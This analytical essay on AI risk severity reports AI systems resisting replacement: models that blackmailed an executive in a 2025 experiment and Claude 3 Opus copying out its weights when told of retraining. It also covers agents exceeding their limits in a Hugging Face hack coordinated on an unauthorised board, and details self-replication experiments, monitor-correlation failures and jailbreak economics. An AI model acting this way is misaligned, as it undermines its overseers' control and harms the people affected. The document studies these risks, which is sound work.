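An attempt to seize power can have outcomes between failure and permanent control of the world, which the phrase "permanent seizure of power" tends to obscure. Suppose that half of all attempts succeed, a third of the successful regimes become permanent, and a third of those extend their control to the whole world. Only one attempt in 18 would then end in total loss. One in nine would put a single country under permanent dictatorship, which would be terrible for its people but leave most of humanity free. The escalation from one country to the world is the least studied of these steps, and it would be most likely if the coup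 happened in the country with the most powerful AI.

### Power that concentrates by degrees

In the essay *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, describes how a democracy could gradually lose its checks on power without a coup. Courts and legislatures have adopted AI much more slowly than the executive, so they may be unable to restrain a government that acts at the speed of AI. Existing laws weren't written for AI that can identify anonymous people, watch whole populations or make official decisions in bulk. If the government told AI tax inspectors to target its opponents, they wouldn't leak, blow the whistle or resign.

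Power could also concentrate through the market. If AI made human labour worthless, the owners of AI might control most wealth and, through it, politics. Barak doubts that this could last in a democracy because too many voters would object. Economic dominance is therefore most dangerous when political checks are also weakening, because voters are then less able to correct it.

Barak guesses that if AI turns out badly, the result will most likely be a "hot mess" of many harms with no single cause. Some of his scenarios would reduce people's power without eliminating it. For example, a country could have a captured tax authority but a free press, or a few dominant companies but honest elections. This kind of misuse would vary continuously in severity, as fraud does.

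The historical evidence supports part of this view. Alberto Fujimori dissolved Peru's Congress in 1992, suspended the constitution and ruled by decree, but he lost power in 2000. Zhu found that a country's democracy score typically falls sharply after an ordinary coup and recovers within two years. After a self-coup, in which the same person stays in office, the decline persists over the same two years.

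Gradual change can still lead to total loss if each step makes the next one harder to resist. For example, a court that has lost control of the police can't do much to protect an election. It is uncertain whether AI would also help the losing side. Barak wants legislatures, courts, journalists and ordinary citizens to have strong AI of their own, and thinks an AI auditor could read more documents than any human watchdog. Officials could also show it more secrets than they would show a person, because they could erase its memory afterwards.

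The Center on Long-Term Risk describes another gradual route, in which a government expands its control in response to other dangers from AI. For example, attempts to stop misaligned AI could create surveillance tools. The centre counts reckless deployment as misuse, as well as intentional harm. It also considers societies that become permanently vulnerable to small groups with cheap weapons, and wars that AI makes more likely or more destructive. It finds war perhaps the most concerning of these, because new technologies have often been destructive through war, and AI-enabled biological and cyber weapons seem feasible soon. Even some specialists in catastrophic misuse, then, do not treat permanent dictatorship as the obvious worst case.

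### How obedient AI raises the risk

People trying to seize power can't use an AI system that won't follow their plan, so Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung see a trade-off between preventing takeovers by AI and preventing takeovers by its operators. A technique that cut the chance of an AI takeover from 10% to 5% would still make the world less safe if it raised the chance of a human takeover from 2% to 8%.

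The trade-off doesn't follow from the meaning of alignment, since a system aligned with everyone whose interests matter would have nobody outside that group to harm. In practice, though, somebody has to train the system. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung distinguish between users, who have to get round a model's safeguards, and designers, who can retrain it. A small amount of further training can undo the training that makes current models refuse harmful requests. Someone who steals the weights gains much the same power as a designer, and a government could coerce the designers.

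How severe the misuse could be depends partly on whether the AI is statically or dynamically aligned. A statically aligned system shares its operators' current goals and keeps them even if the operators change their minds, while a dynamically aligned system adopts the new goals. Dynamic alignment is more useful for a long and complicated plot because the operator can keep adjusting the plan. A static system might turn against its operator as soon as their aims diverge. But static alignment might better serve a ruler who wants an ideology to survive unchanged for centuries.

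Developers could give AI the goal of resisting misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think a highly capable agent with that goal would mostly succeed, but they doubt developers will make the goal strong enough. Customers want assistants that do as they ask. Many safety researchers also want AI to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct or redirect it, but whoever gains control of a corrigible system can redirect it too.

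Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models has a section on avoiding harmful concentrations of power. Barak supports the aim but thinks relying on a model's character to prevent a power grab is "doomed to fail". A model inside a classified network has little information about events outside it, so it may not know it is helping with a coup. Armed forces will want systems that follow predictable rules, and will press suppliers for models that refuse less. Barak also objects on principle to an AI that leaks secrets when it disapproves of its government, because that would let a machine make a political decision.

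Soldiers can check tyranny by refusing to fire on a crowd, and an AI army that couldn't refuse orders would lack that check. But an AI army that decides for itself which governments are legitimate could carry out its own coup. The safest designs may be ones that can refuse an order but can't otherwise resist it. Refusal alone would prevent a plotter from using the army while giving a misaligned system little additional power.

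Some measures avoid the trade-off. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think compulsory outside risk assessments and less competition between developers would probably reduce both dangers. They also expect social conditions to affect the risk of misuse more than the risk of a sudden AI takeover, since misuse depends on who has access and who is watching them. Their argument about current techniques covers only a few, and they call the matter "necessarily speculative". The argument is better evidence that a trade-off exists than of how large it is.

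### Human and AI takeovers compared

A human plotter and a misaligned AI would have to solve many of the same problems.

| Step | Human plotter | Misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Secure helpers | Make AI systems loyal, openly or in secret | Win over other AI systems, or deceive people |
| Gain access to weapons and computers | May already have it through an official position | Has to receive it from people or steal it |
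| Avoid detection | Hide the plan from colleagues and auditors | Hide its aims from developers and monitors |
| Overcome resistance | Defeat or deter everyone who might intervene | Defeat or deter everyone who might intervene |
| Keep control | Keep the AI loyal and settle the succession | Maintain its own industry, or keep people working for it |

A human trying to seize power starts with better access and more legitimacy than an AI. The AI's main advantage comes at the end, because it doesn't face the risk that its most capable subordinates have goals of their own.

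A human plotter, like a misaligned AI, would try to seize power only when the chance of success makes trying better than waiting. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts*, a draft chapter by Zhu, argues that nobody would stage a coup without some assurance of success, given the penalties for failure. It counts 491 attempts since 1950 in more than 12,000 country-years, or about one per country every 25 years, and about half succeeded. Coup attempts are therefore rare but often succeed, as we would expect if most potential plotters are waiting for a good opportunity.

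Half of coup attempts fail, even though the plotters stake their lives on the result. If plotters judge their chances correctly, they act on average when the odds are about even. Waiting is dangerous because the ruler may dismiss them or a fellow conspirator may betray them, and they also grow old. A plotter whose only accomplices are secretly loyal AI systems has less to fear from delay and could wait for much better odds. There would then be fewer attempts and fewer visible failures, but a larger share of attempts would succeed.

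Competition could instead push human plotters to act early. If a company's head expects rivals to match its best model within three months, waiting means losing the opportunity, so a coup with a 30% chance of success might look attractive. Human plotters in a close race would then make more failed attempts than a patient AI would. Each failure might lead to better security, or to a crackdown like Turkey's.

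An AI-enabled coup could also begin as misuse and end as misalignment. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that a person who attempts such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned AI to take power for itself, because the plotter has to trust the AI and can't easily use other people to control it. The AI systems might still hand power to the plotter, which would show that they can take over a country and are willing to give up control of it. If they keep power instead, the plotter will already have removed the people who might have stopped them.

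## Experiments on self-replicating AI

A misaligned AI system running on one server can do only as much harm as that server allows, and only until someone turns it off. A system that copies itself to other machines can escape both limits. If the copies multiply faster than people remove them, the harm keeps growing until something else stops it. The same is true of a computer worm or a contagious virus, no matter who released it.

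### The threshold at one

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of new copies that each copy produces before it stops working or someone removes it. If R is 0.9, one original leads on average to 0.9 copies, then 0.81, then 0.729 and so on. Counting the original, the expected total is

1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10

If R is 1.1, the sum has no limit. Most lines of copies still die out, because a few early failures are enough to end them. Suppose the number of new copies varies randomly from one copy to the next, following a Poisson distribution (the usual pattern for independent chance events). A line dies out only if the lines of all its first copies die out too, so the probability q of dying out satisfies

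q = e^(R(q − 1))

For an R of 1.1, the smaller solution is about 0.82, which means that about 82% of lines die out. The other 18% grow until they run out of resources or defenders stop them. The table gives the chance that one original leads to at least a given number of copies in total, if resources are unlimited.

| Reproduction number | 100 copies | 1,000 copies | 1 million copies |
|---|---|---|---|
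| 0.9 | 1.7% | 0.001% | practically 0% |
| 1 | 8% | 2.5% | 0.08% |
| 1.1 | 19% | 18% | 18% |

A small change in R therefore greatly changes the severity profile. When R is 0.9, a line that reaches 100 copies has less than a 0.1% chance of reaching 1,000. When R is 1, the chance is about 32%, and it is the same for each further tenfold increase, so the profile is a power law with alpha 0.5. When R is 1.1, the chance is 92%, and almost every line that reaches 1,000 keeps growing. Gradual improvement from one AI model to the next could thus increase the number of copies from a handful to a vast number.

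Righetti's engineered viruses either die out or cause an epidemic for the same reason, so replication can make the harm from misuse, like the harm from misalignment, either very small or very large. An attacker can raise the chance of an epidemic by starting with many copies. If R is 1.1, ten separate originals have an 86% chance of starting at least one line that keeps growing.

### Agents that help one another

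Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, apply similar arithmetic to AI agents that break into computers in order to run more agents. In each period, an agent's attempt succeeds with probability p and a success adds κ agents on average, while a fraction μ of the existing agents stop working or lose access. An agent lasts 1/μ periods on average, so

R = κp / μ

If the agents work alone, R is the same for ten agents as for 10,000. If they share what they discover, a larger group is more likely to succeed. Crawley and Tanaka assume that

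p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(N/N₀)^(−β)

where N is the number of agents, p₀ is the success rate in a test with N₀ agents, and β measures how much additional agents help. In their example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time but would need to succeed 20% of the time to replace their losses. With β at 0.035, doubling the number of agents reduces the failure rate by only about 2%. Even so, a group of more than about 463 agents would grow. A company that tested 16 would see the group shrink and might wrongly conclude that the model was safe in any number. If β were twice as high, the threshold would be only about 86 agents.

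These numbers are invented, and Crawley and Tanaka call their theory a toy. It assumes that suitable computers never run out and that a large group is no easier to detect than a small one. If either assumption is wrong, the threshold could be higher or not exist. But the theory identifies a gap in testing. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on a famous mathematical problem, but its published results on cybersecurity tasks cover groups of at most 16. Crawley and Tanaka recommend increasing the number of agents gradually and measuring how their abilities change.

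### Separate skills and easy copying

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes the rogue replication threat model, which METR, a research group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, introduced in 2024. It concerns autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown. Besides copying themselves, the agents would have to buy or steal computing power, survive attempts to remove them, and do all this well enough for each copy to produce more than one successor.

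RepliBench, a set of tests from Britain's AI Security Institute, measures many of these skills separately. Its 20 groups of tasks cover getting money and computing power, obtaining a model's weights, setting up a copy on a new machine and keeping access to that machine. For example, a model might have to pass a financial service's identity checks or buy computing power from a cloud provider.

In the original 2025 results, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups. This measure is generous, because a model that succeeds in only 7% of independent attempts has about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten.

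The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives average success rates for 11 of the 20 groups. The best model from early 2023 scored below 5%, and by summer 2025 two models scored above 60%. Models were best at getting money and computing power, and worse at setting up copies and keeping access. In a real attempt, a model would have to complete all the stages in sequence without anyone noticing. A model with a 60% chance at each of four stages would complete all four only 13% of the time.

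The institute thought models at the time were unlikely to be able to replicate themselves in the real world. The institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect RepliBench score would not prove that a model could replicate itself, or that it would try to.

A group at Fudan University in China reported in 2025 that AI systems could replicate themselves with no human intervention, and that Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), did so in 70% of trials. Air and colleagues point out that the researchers had given the model direct access to the machine it copied itself to. The experiment therefore showed that a fairly small model could install a working copy of itself, but not that it could get into someone else's computer.

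*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed both studies. It judged the Fudan results weak evidence that models could replicate autonomously and the RepliBench results weak evidence that they couldn't. Its rules for combining conflicting studies gave an overall rating of "speculative", which describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of replication. It also noted that neither study showed a model sustaining replication against realistic obstacles.

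The two sets of results conflict less than that rating suggests, because a model could be good at installing copies on a machine it already controls but bad at getting and keeping machines. The review also covers only studies available by August 2025, and later experiments have gone further.

### Copies that made more copies

In more than 1,000 runs, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research told models to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and set up a working AI model on it. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests. The Qwen models copied themselves, but the Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they copied a Qwen model. The table shows how often several of the models succeeded against the first server.

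| Model | Success rate, excluding refusals | Success rate, all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33% | 27% |

Refusals are weak protection here, because people can remove an open-weight model's safety training. The models also became much more capable between releases, with Claude's success rate rising from 6% to 81% in nine months. Most of the weaker models broke into the server far more often than they installed a copy.

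The researchers also tested whether copies could make further copies. They started Qwen3.6-27B once with a single prompt on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to a server in the United States, that copy spread to Finland, and the next one spread to India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help, and the last copy was still working when the researchers ended the experiment. In separate trials with the larger Qwen3.5-122B, copies on the second and third machines succeeded 9% and 6% of the time, compared with 19% for the original, though the targets differed.

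The conditions were easy because each server had one simple flaw and no defences, and the researchers told the model where to find it. Each server also had the specialised chips needed to run the model, which few computers on the internet have. Air and colleagues think that finding servers with both the right chips and weak enough security is probably the main obstacle to replication outside the laboratory, but they did not test this.

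The reproduction number, R, depends on both the success rate, which was 33%, and how many attempts a copy makes before someone removes it. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, and Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. A copy that made one attempt an hour for ten days would make 240 attempts. If it succeeded on 33% of servers as easy as those in the experiment and never on others, R would be about 1 if one server in 80 was that easy, and about 0.08 if only one in 1,000 was.

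Palisade's results probably understate how well current models can break into computers, because its targets were easy and GPT-6 Astra has since broken into the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network. The shortage of computers that can run a large model would still slow their replication.

### Whether an AI would try

In the Palisade experiments, people told the models to replicate, which is how a criminal might start an AI worm, whereas a misaligned AI would need its own reason to replicate. Air and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. When given the chance, the model copied its weights out in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. In another study, more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when they had access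 to a cluster of computers and were under pressure to keep a service running.

An AI doesn't need to value its own survival to copy itself. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes two tests of self-replication. In one, an agent has to balance the load on a service, and making more copies could be a way to do the job. In the other, an automated process periodically shuts down deployed services to free up resources, which could give an agent a reason to make replacements. However, both tests create a particular motive or opportunity to replicate. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* quotes the AI Security Institute as saying there was "not yet evidence" of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

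AI companies have given replication less weight in their safety policies even as models have got better at it. Anthropic at first included autonomous replication among the thresholds that trigger stricter safeguards. It downgraded the ability to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from that set of thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer affects whether a model can be released.

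### Amodei's warning about the internet

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, worries that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet". A botnet is a network of hijacked devices under common control. He thinks this could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and more later if AI becomes more powerful without the necessary guardrails.

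This claim is about what a swarm could do between March and September 2027, not what one will do. It assumes the swarm would be more capable than current swarms and about as misaligned. It covers control of other people's machines, whether or not the agents copy themselves onto them.

Amodei's main evidence is the July hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI agents and the acceleration of AI progress. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents had coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that there were roughly 700 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another. Amodei emphasises that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and sacrificed themselves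 for the group, though he acknowledges that the economic damage was minimal.

The hack is good evidence that large groups of agents can cooperate on something their developer did not want. It is much weaker evidence about growth, because the agents did not have to find and keep their own computing power.

Security experts disagreed about the warning. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) quotes Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify, who thinks taking over the whole internet would be nearly impossible and very expensive because it has so many different networks and technologies. Greg Notch of Expel called the idea of a malicious swarm "far-fetched" and objected that people can invent endless plots if they don't have to show how the plots would happen. Sabin also notes that OpenAI had turned off the agents' safety classifiers for the test. Rahul Madduluri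 of Doppel, however, thinks persistent swarms could already do many billions of dollars of damage, since they would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers.

Others rejected Amodei's interpretation of the hack. In ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026), Vishal Misra of Columbia University says that the agents did what their training rewarded and that the security around them was extremely lax. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne, who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, blames negligence. They may be right about why the agents got out, but their explanations don't establish how far a more capable group of agents could spread after a similar mistake. The objections about cost and the variety of networks are more relevant to that question.

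Amodei's near-term warning is about damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. That would be at least 20 times the US government's estimate for NotPetya, but less than the trillion dollars in Carlsmith's fourth premise. A model that includes only minor failures and total loss would leave out harm of this intermediate size.

### What would limit growth

Even a population of AI copies with a reproduction number far above 1 would stop growing when it ran out of suitable servers. If the number of copies doubled every day, one copy would become 10,000 in about two weeks and a million in 20 days, but if only 10,000 suitable servers existed, growth would end after two weeks. Replication can therefore produce a less severe and a more severe cluster of outcomes without the more severe one being total loss, because copies on 10,000 hijacked servers could do enormous damage and still leave people in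 control.

Computing power is the most obvious limit. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute told Sabin that ordinary botnets cost little to run because they use other people's devices, while an AI swarm needs models and computing power. If the agents rely on a commercial model, its provider can monitor them and cut them off. If they run an open-weight model, someone has to pay for the hardware. Lee sees this as a clear means of control that people have never had over botnets.

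Hardware costs would only loosely limit a small population of AI copies. The smaller models in Palisade's experiments run on a chip that rents for $1 to $2 an hour, so a copy would have to earn $24 to $48 a day to pay for itself, and more to pay for a second copy. A million copies would cost $24 million to $48 million a day and would need a million chips, which would probably push up the price. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute points out that an AI running on rented hardware would be out of its developer's reach. The people paying for that hardware might not know the AI was running on it.

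Agents could also control devices that can't run an AI model. 字母榜's *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026), a Chinese article on Amodei's warning, reports that the Mirai botnet infected more than 65,000 devices on its first day in 2016 and more than 600,000 at its peak. A few agents on powerful servers could direct a botnet like that, so a shortage of chips would not limit its size. Defenders might be able to disable it by finding those servers. People can also use AI to write a worm that contains no AI. Researchers at Calif used AI models to help build one that could take over WeChat accounts and spread to the victims' contacts without anyone clicking anything.

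Faster detection lowers R. If a copy produces one successor every five days and survives for ten, R is 2. If defenders find it in four days, R is 0.8 and the number of copies falls. Copying a large model leaves signs, including a transfer of about 119 gigabytes and heavy use of specialised chips. However, AI companies make similar transfers every day. The agents in Palisade's experiments also varied how they moved and set up the copies, so defenders could not rely on a single pattern.

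Authorities have shut down large botnets together before. In March 2026 the United States, Germany and Canada acted against four that had infected more than 3 million devices, mostly cameras, video recorders and routers. But if R stays above 1, removing most copies of an AI only delays its growth. If the number of copies doubled every week and authorities removed 99% of them, the population would recover in less than seven weeks. To end the growth, authorities would also have to find new copies faster or fix the weakness that let the AI spread. Agents that depend on one another's help would be easier to stop, because after authorities cut their number below Crawley and Tanaka's threshold, those left could not replace their losses.

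## The same failure across many copies of a model

Companies already run many copies of the same model, so an AI system doesn't have to replicate itself to exist in large numbers. The copies have the same weights, so they have the same flaws. One flaw can make many copies fail together, which is called common-mode failure. This can make harm bimodal, meaning that it tends to be either small or very large, even if no AI system is waiting for an opportunity to cause harm.

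### One failure a day, or 1,000 at once

Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of a model, and each has a 0.1% chance of failing dangerously on a given day. The table shows how many copies fail in a day if the failures are independent, if one shared flaw causes all of them, and if a shared flaw accounts for half of each copy's risk.

| Copies that fail in a day | Independent failures | One shared flaw | Half of the risk shared |
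|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 99.9% | 61% |
| 1 to 9 | 63% | 0% | 39% |
| 10 to 999 | about 1 in 9 million | 0% | practically 0% |
| All 1,000 | practically 0% | 0.1% | 0.05% |

The average is one failure a day in all three cases. If copies fail independently, the company regularly sees small problems. If all copies share one flaw, the company goes about 1,000 days on average without any failure and then loses every copy at once. If half of the risk is shared, the company could see single copies fail for years and learn almost nothing about the chance that all of them fail together.

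Identical copies still need a common trigger to fail at the same time. Copies of a chatbot are usually handling different conversations, so a flaw triggered only by an odd question will show up in one copy at a time. A date, a news event or a faulty update could affect them all at once.

Harm in the upper cluster also isn't necessarily total. If 1,000 copies each lose a customer $100, the damage is $100,000. The damage can exceed the sum of the individual harms when the failures overwhelm the response, as when a power grid that could cope with losing one power station loses most of them. Common-mode failures produce two clusters only when a few models handle most tasks. If many models are in use, some with a thousand users and some with a hundred million, the failures will come in many sizes.

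### Whether advanced AIs will be alike

AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger expects advanced AI systems to be alike. He argues that training an advanced model costs far more than running it, so its developer can afford to run many copies, and most other organisations will find it cheaper to license the model than to train their own. Rivals that do train their own will imitate the method that worked, because a failed training run is expensive. Developers will then use the first model to help build the next, which is likely to inherit its aims. He expects smaller and more reckless developers to catch up with the first model eventually, but by then the leading models will be too far ahead for this to matter. His argument started the online discussion in which Kokotajlo and Shah disagreed about warning shots.

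If Hubinger is right, either nearly all advanced AIs will be aligned or nearly all will be misaligned. Misaligned AIs could also coordinate easily and act at the same time, without any failed attempts beforehand. The alignment of the first advanced system would then matter a great deal.

Shah replied that he expected developers to use similar algorithms but to fine-tune their models on different data for different jobs, and he thought alignment depended heavily on fine-tuning. Hubinger answered that fine-tuning a very general system mostly determines which task it does and leaves its underlying aims unchanged. Shah also doubted that similar systems would cooperate so easily, because humans are very similar to one another and still fail to cooperate. He did expect most AIs to end up about equally aligned, but for the more hopeful reason that people would work to align them all.

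Other participants disagreed about what developers would do. One thought developers would try many different methods as long as nobody knew how to align an advanced AI. Another pointed out that rival air forces fly fighter planes of much the same design.

Hubinger was right that many organisations would use the same few models, but the market is more varied than his argument suggests. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers. How far a flaw could spread therefore depends on whether models from different companies fail in the same way.

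### Mistakes that different models share

Different models often make the same mistakes, at least on test questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 349 models on another. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first set and 42% on the second. Random choices among the wrong answers would have matched 33% and 13% of the time.

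Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. As models improve, they may therefore make fewer mistakes but be more likely to share the ones that remain.

Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for a job. When each employer ranked applicants with a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the rankings had been random and independent, only 0.3% would have got none. Part of the difference is legitimate, because some applicants were less suitable.

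Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Each model was wrong on roughly a third of the 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their mistakes were independent. By Kohli's measure, the nine models provided about as much information as two independent ones.

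New wording, a different order of options and more randomness in the answers hardly changed this, and asking the models to reason step by step made their mistakes slightly more alike. This is some evidence that different prompts won't make AIs fail differently. But Kohli gave all nine models the same new prompt each time, and did not fine-tune them for different jobs. Some of the shared mistakes may also be reasonable readings, since the correct answer was whatever most of 100 people chose, and they often disagreed.

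Chen found that all 67 models tested got the same 17 of 330 maths problems wrong (5.2%), about twice as many as a standard statistical model predicted from the similarity between pairs of models. At least one of 52 models answered each multiple-choice science question correctly, but when Chen removed the answer options from 79 of those questions, every model failed the same ten. Guessing probably explains much of the difference, because if 52 models guessed independently among four options, the chance that all would be wrong is about one in 3 million.

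Comparing models two at a time can miss the risk that they all fail together. For example, three models might each fail half the time, with every pair failing together a quarter of the time, as they would if their failures were independent. If the number of failures is always zero or two, the three models never all fail at once. If it is always one or three, all three fail together a quarter of the time. Pairwise comparisons would give the same results in both cases.

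These experiments measure mistakes, not misaligned aims, and a very hard maths problem can defeat unrelated systems without any shared flaw. They matter more directly for oversight, because companies use AI models to check other AI models. If two monitors miss dangerous actions at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the chance that both miss one is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

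Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of dangerous actions. Together they miss 1% of dangerous actions if their errors are independent, but 10% if they always miss the same ones, in which case the second monitor adds nothing.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) measured this correlation in 15 open-weight models, using their internal activity to infer which claims each model accepted as true. With one method, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. In the example, that would lower the share of actions that both monitors miss from 4.2% to 3.3%. Halving each monitor's own miss rate instead would lower it to 2%. In the paper's tests, pairs from different families accepted the same false claim 8.9% of the time, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. A second method showed no benefit from pairing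 different families.

### Blackmail by models from five developers

Models from rival companies can also misbehave in the same way. In 2025 Anthropic put 16 models in charge of a fictional company's email. Each model learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of trials, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. If those five models faced this situation at once and acted independently, all five would resort to blackmail about 47% of the time.

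Fortune (2025) quotes the researchers as saying that this consistency is "not a quirk of any particular company's approach". But the rates varied a lot, even within one company. OpenAI's GPT-4o blackmailed in only 15% of trials, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick never did with the same prompt. The researchers had designed the scenario so that blackmail seemed to be the only way for the model to protect its goals, which is rarely the case in real situations. The experiment supports Hubinger's view that separate developers can produce similar flaws, but not his stronger claim that nearly all systems will be equally misaligned.

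### Three faulty updates

Companies have already released flawed models to all their users at once. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. The update made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, the model endorsed harmful and delusional statements.

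OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that several changes had each looked beneficial but may have combined to make the model sycophantic. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. The company's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The flaw was live for four to five days.

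xAI's chatbot Grok went wrong faster and more visibly. On July 8, 2025, it praised Adolf Hitler in public posts on X and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that an update the night before had accidentally brought back a set of old instructions, and that it was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. A few days earlier, as Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, describes, xAI had also told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims.

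xAI blamed code that was independent of the language model, according to KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). If so, prompts and tools don't always make copies of a model more varied, as critics of Hubinger's argument might hope. They can be the shared cause of a failure.

The most expensive of the three updates was to security software, not a language model. On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to Windows computers that ran its software, and they crashed. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines were affected, less than 1% of all Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. The insurance company Parametrix estimated the direct losses of Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion.

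CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which protected computers that had been switched off during that time. Apple and Linux machines were never at risk. But many of the crashed computers couldn't start up to receive the correction, so staff had to repair them by hand. After six days, about 97% of the affected systems were back online.

The two chatbots were easier to fix because they ran on their developers' own servers, where the developers could change every copy at once. Their harm was also limited because they mostly produced text. If the sycophantic model had been an agent with access to bank accounts, restoring the old version would not have recovered any money it had lost.

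### When a rollback would not be enough

Companies can limit the damage from a shared fault by releasing updates in stages. If CrowdStrike had sent its file to 1% of the machines first and waited an hour, it would probably have crashed about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million. The company adopted staged releases after the outage. But staged releases catch only faults that show up quickly. OpenAI tested its update on a small group and missed the flaw, partly because those users liked the update. Staged releases also wouldn't catch a misaligned model that behaved well until the release was complete.

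Restoring an earlier version helps only if that version lacks the flaw. If models inherit their aims from the models that helped build them, as Hubinger expects, the earlier version may be misaligned too. A hospital or an army that can't work without the model may be unable to switch it off while developers look for a safe replacement. The model might also resist being switched off, or have copies on servers that its developer doesn't control.

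*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues) acknowledges that a version of Claude could turn out to have harmful values. It asks Claude to put human oversight ahead of its other values so that people can correct such problems before they spread. If training Claude to do this works, a rollback would be easier, but every copy could also share any flaw in that training.

### Shared weaknesses that help attackers

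Misuse can also exploit a failure that many copies share. A jailbreak is a prompt or technique that gets round a model's safeguards, and one that works on one copy will usually work on the others. Suppose 1,000 criminals ask a model for help each year. If its safeguards stop each of them independently 90% of the time, about 100 get help every year. If the only way to get help is a jailbreak that someone has a 10% chance of finding and publishing in a given year, the average is still 100, but all 1,000 get help in about one year in ten and nobody does in the other years. Police who could cope with 100 AI-assisted criminals every year might not cope with 1,000 in a single year.

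A developer can block a published jailbreak for every user of its own servers, much as OpenAI replaced its sycophantic model, but it can't correct copies made from stolen weights. Thieves can make as many copies as their hardware allows and pass the weights on to others.

A jailbreak or stolen model shared by many criminals would sharply increase the number of attacks, but the damage from each would vary widely because the criminals differ in skill, resources and aims. Most might commit ordinary fraud while a few attempted something much worse. The damage from misaligned copies of one model might vary less, because the copies could share an aim as well as abilities. Insurers worry about both cases because thousands of customers could make claims at the same time.

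## The incident record from 2023 to 2026

AI has already done harm through both misuse and misalignment, and several public databases list the cases. The worst clearly documented misuse events each killed a few people or cost tens of millions of dollars. In the best-documented cases of misalignment, AI agents broke into computers or websites but did little measurable damage.

### Four databases

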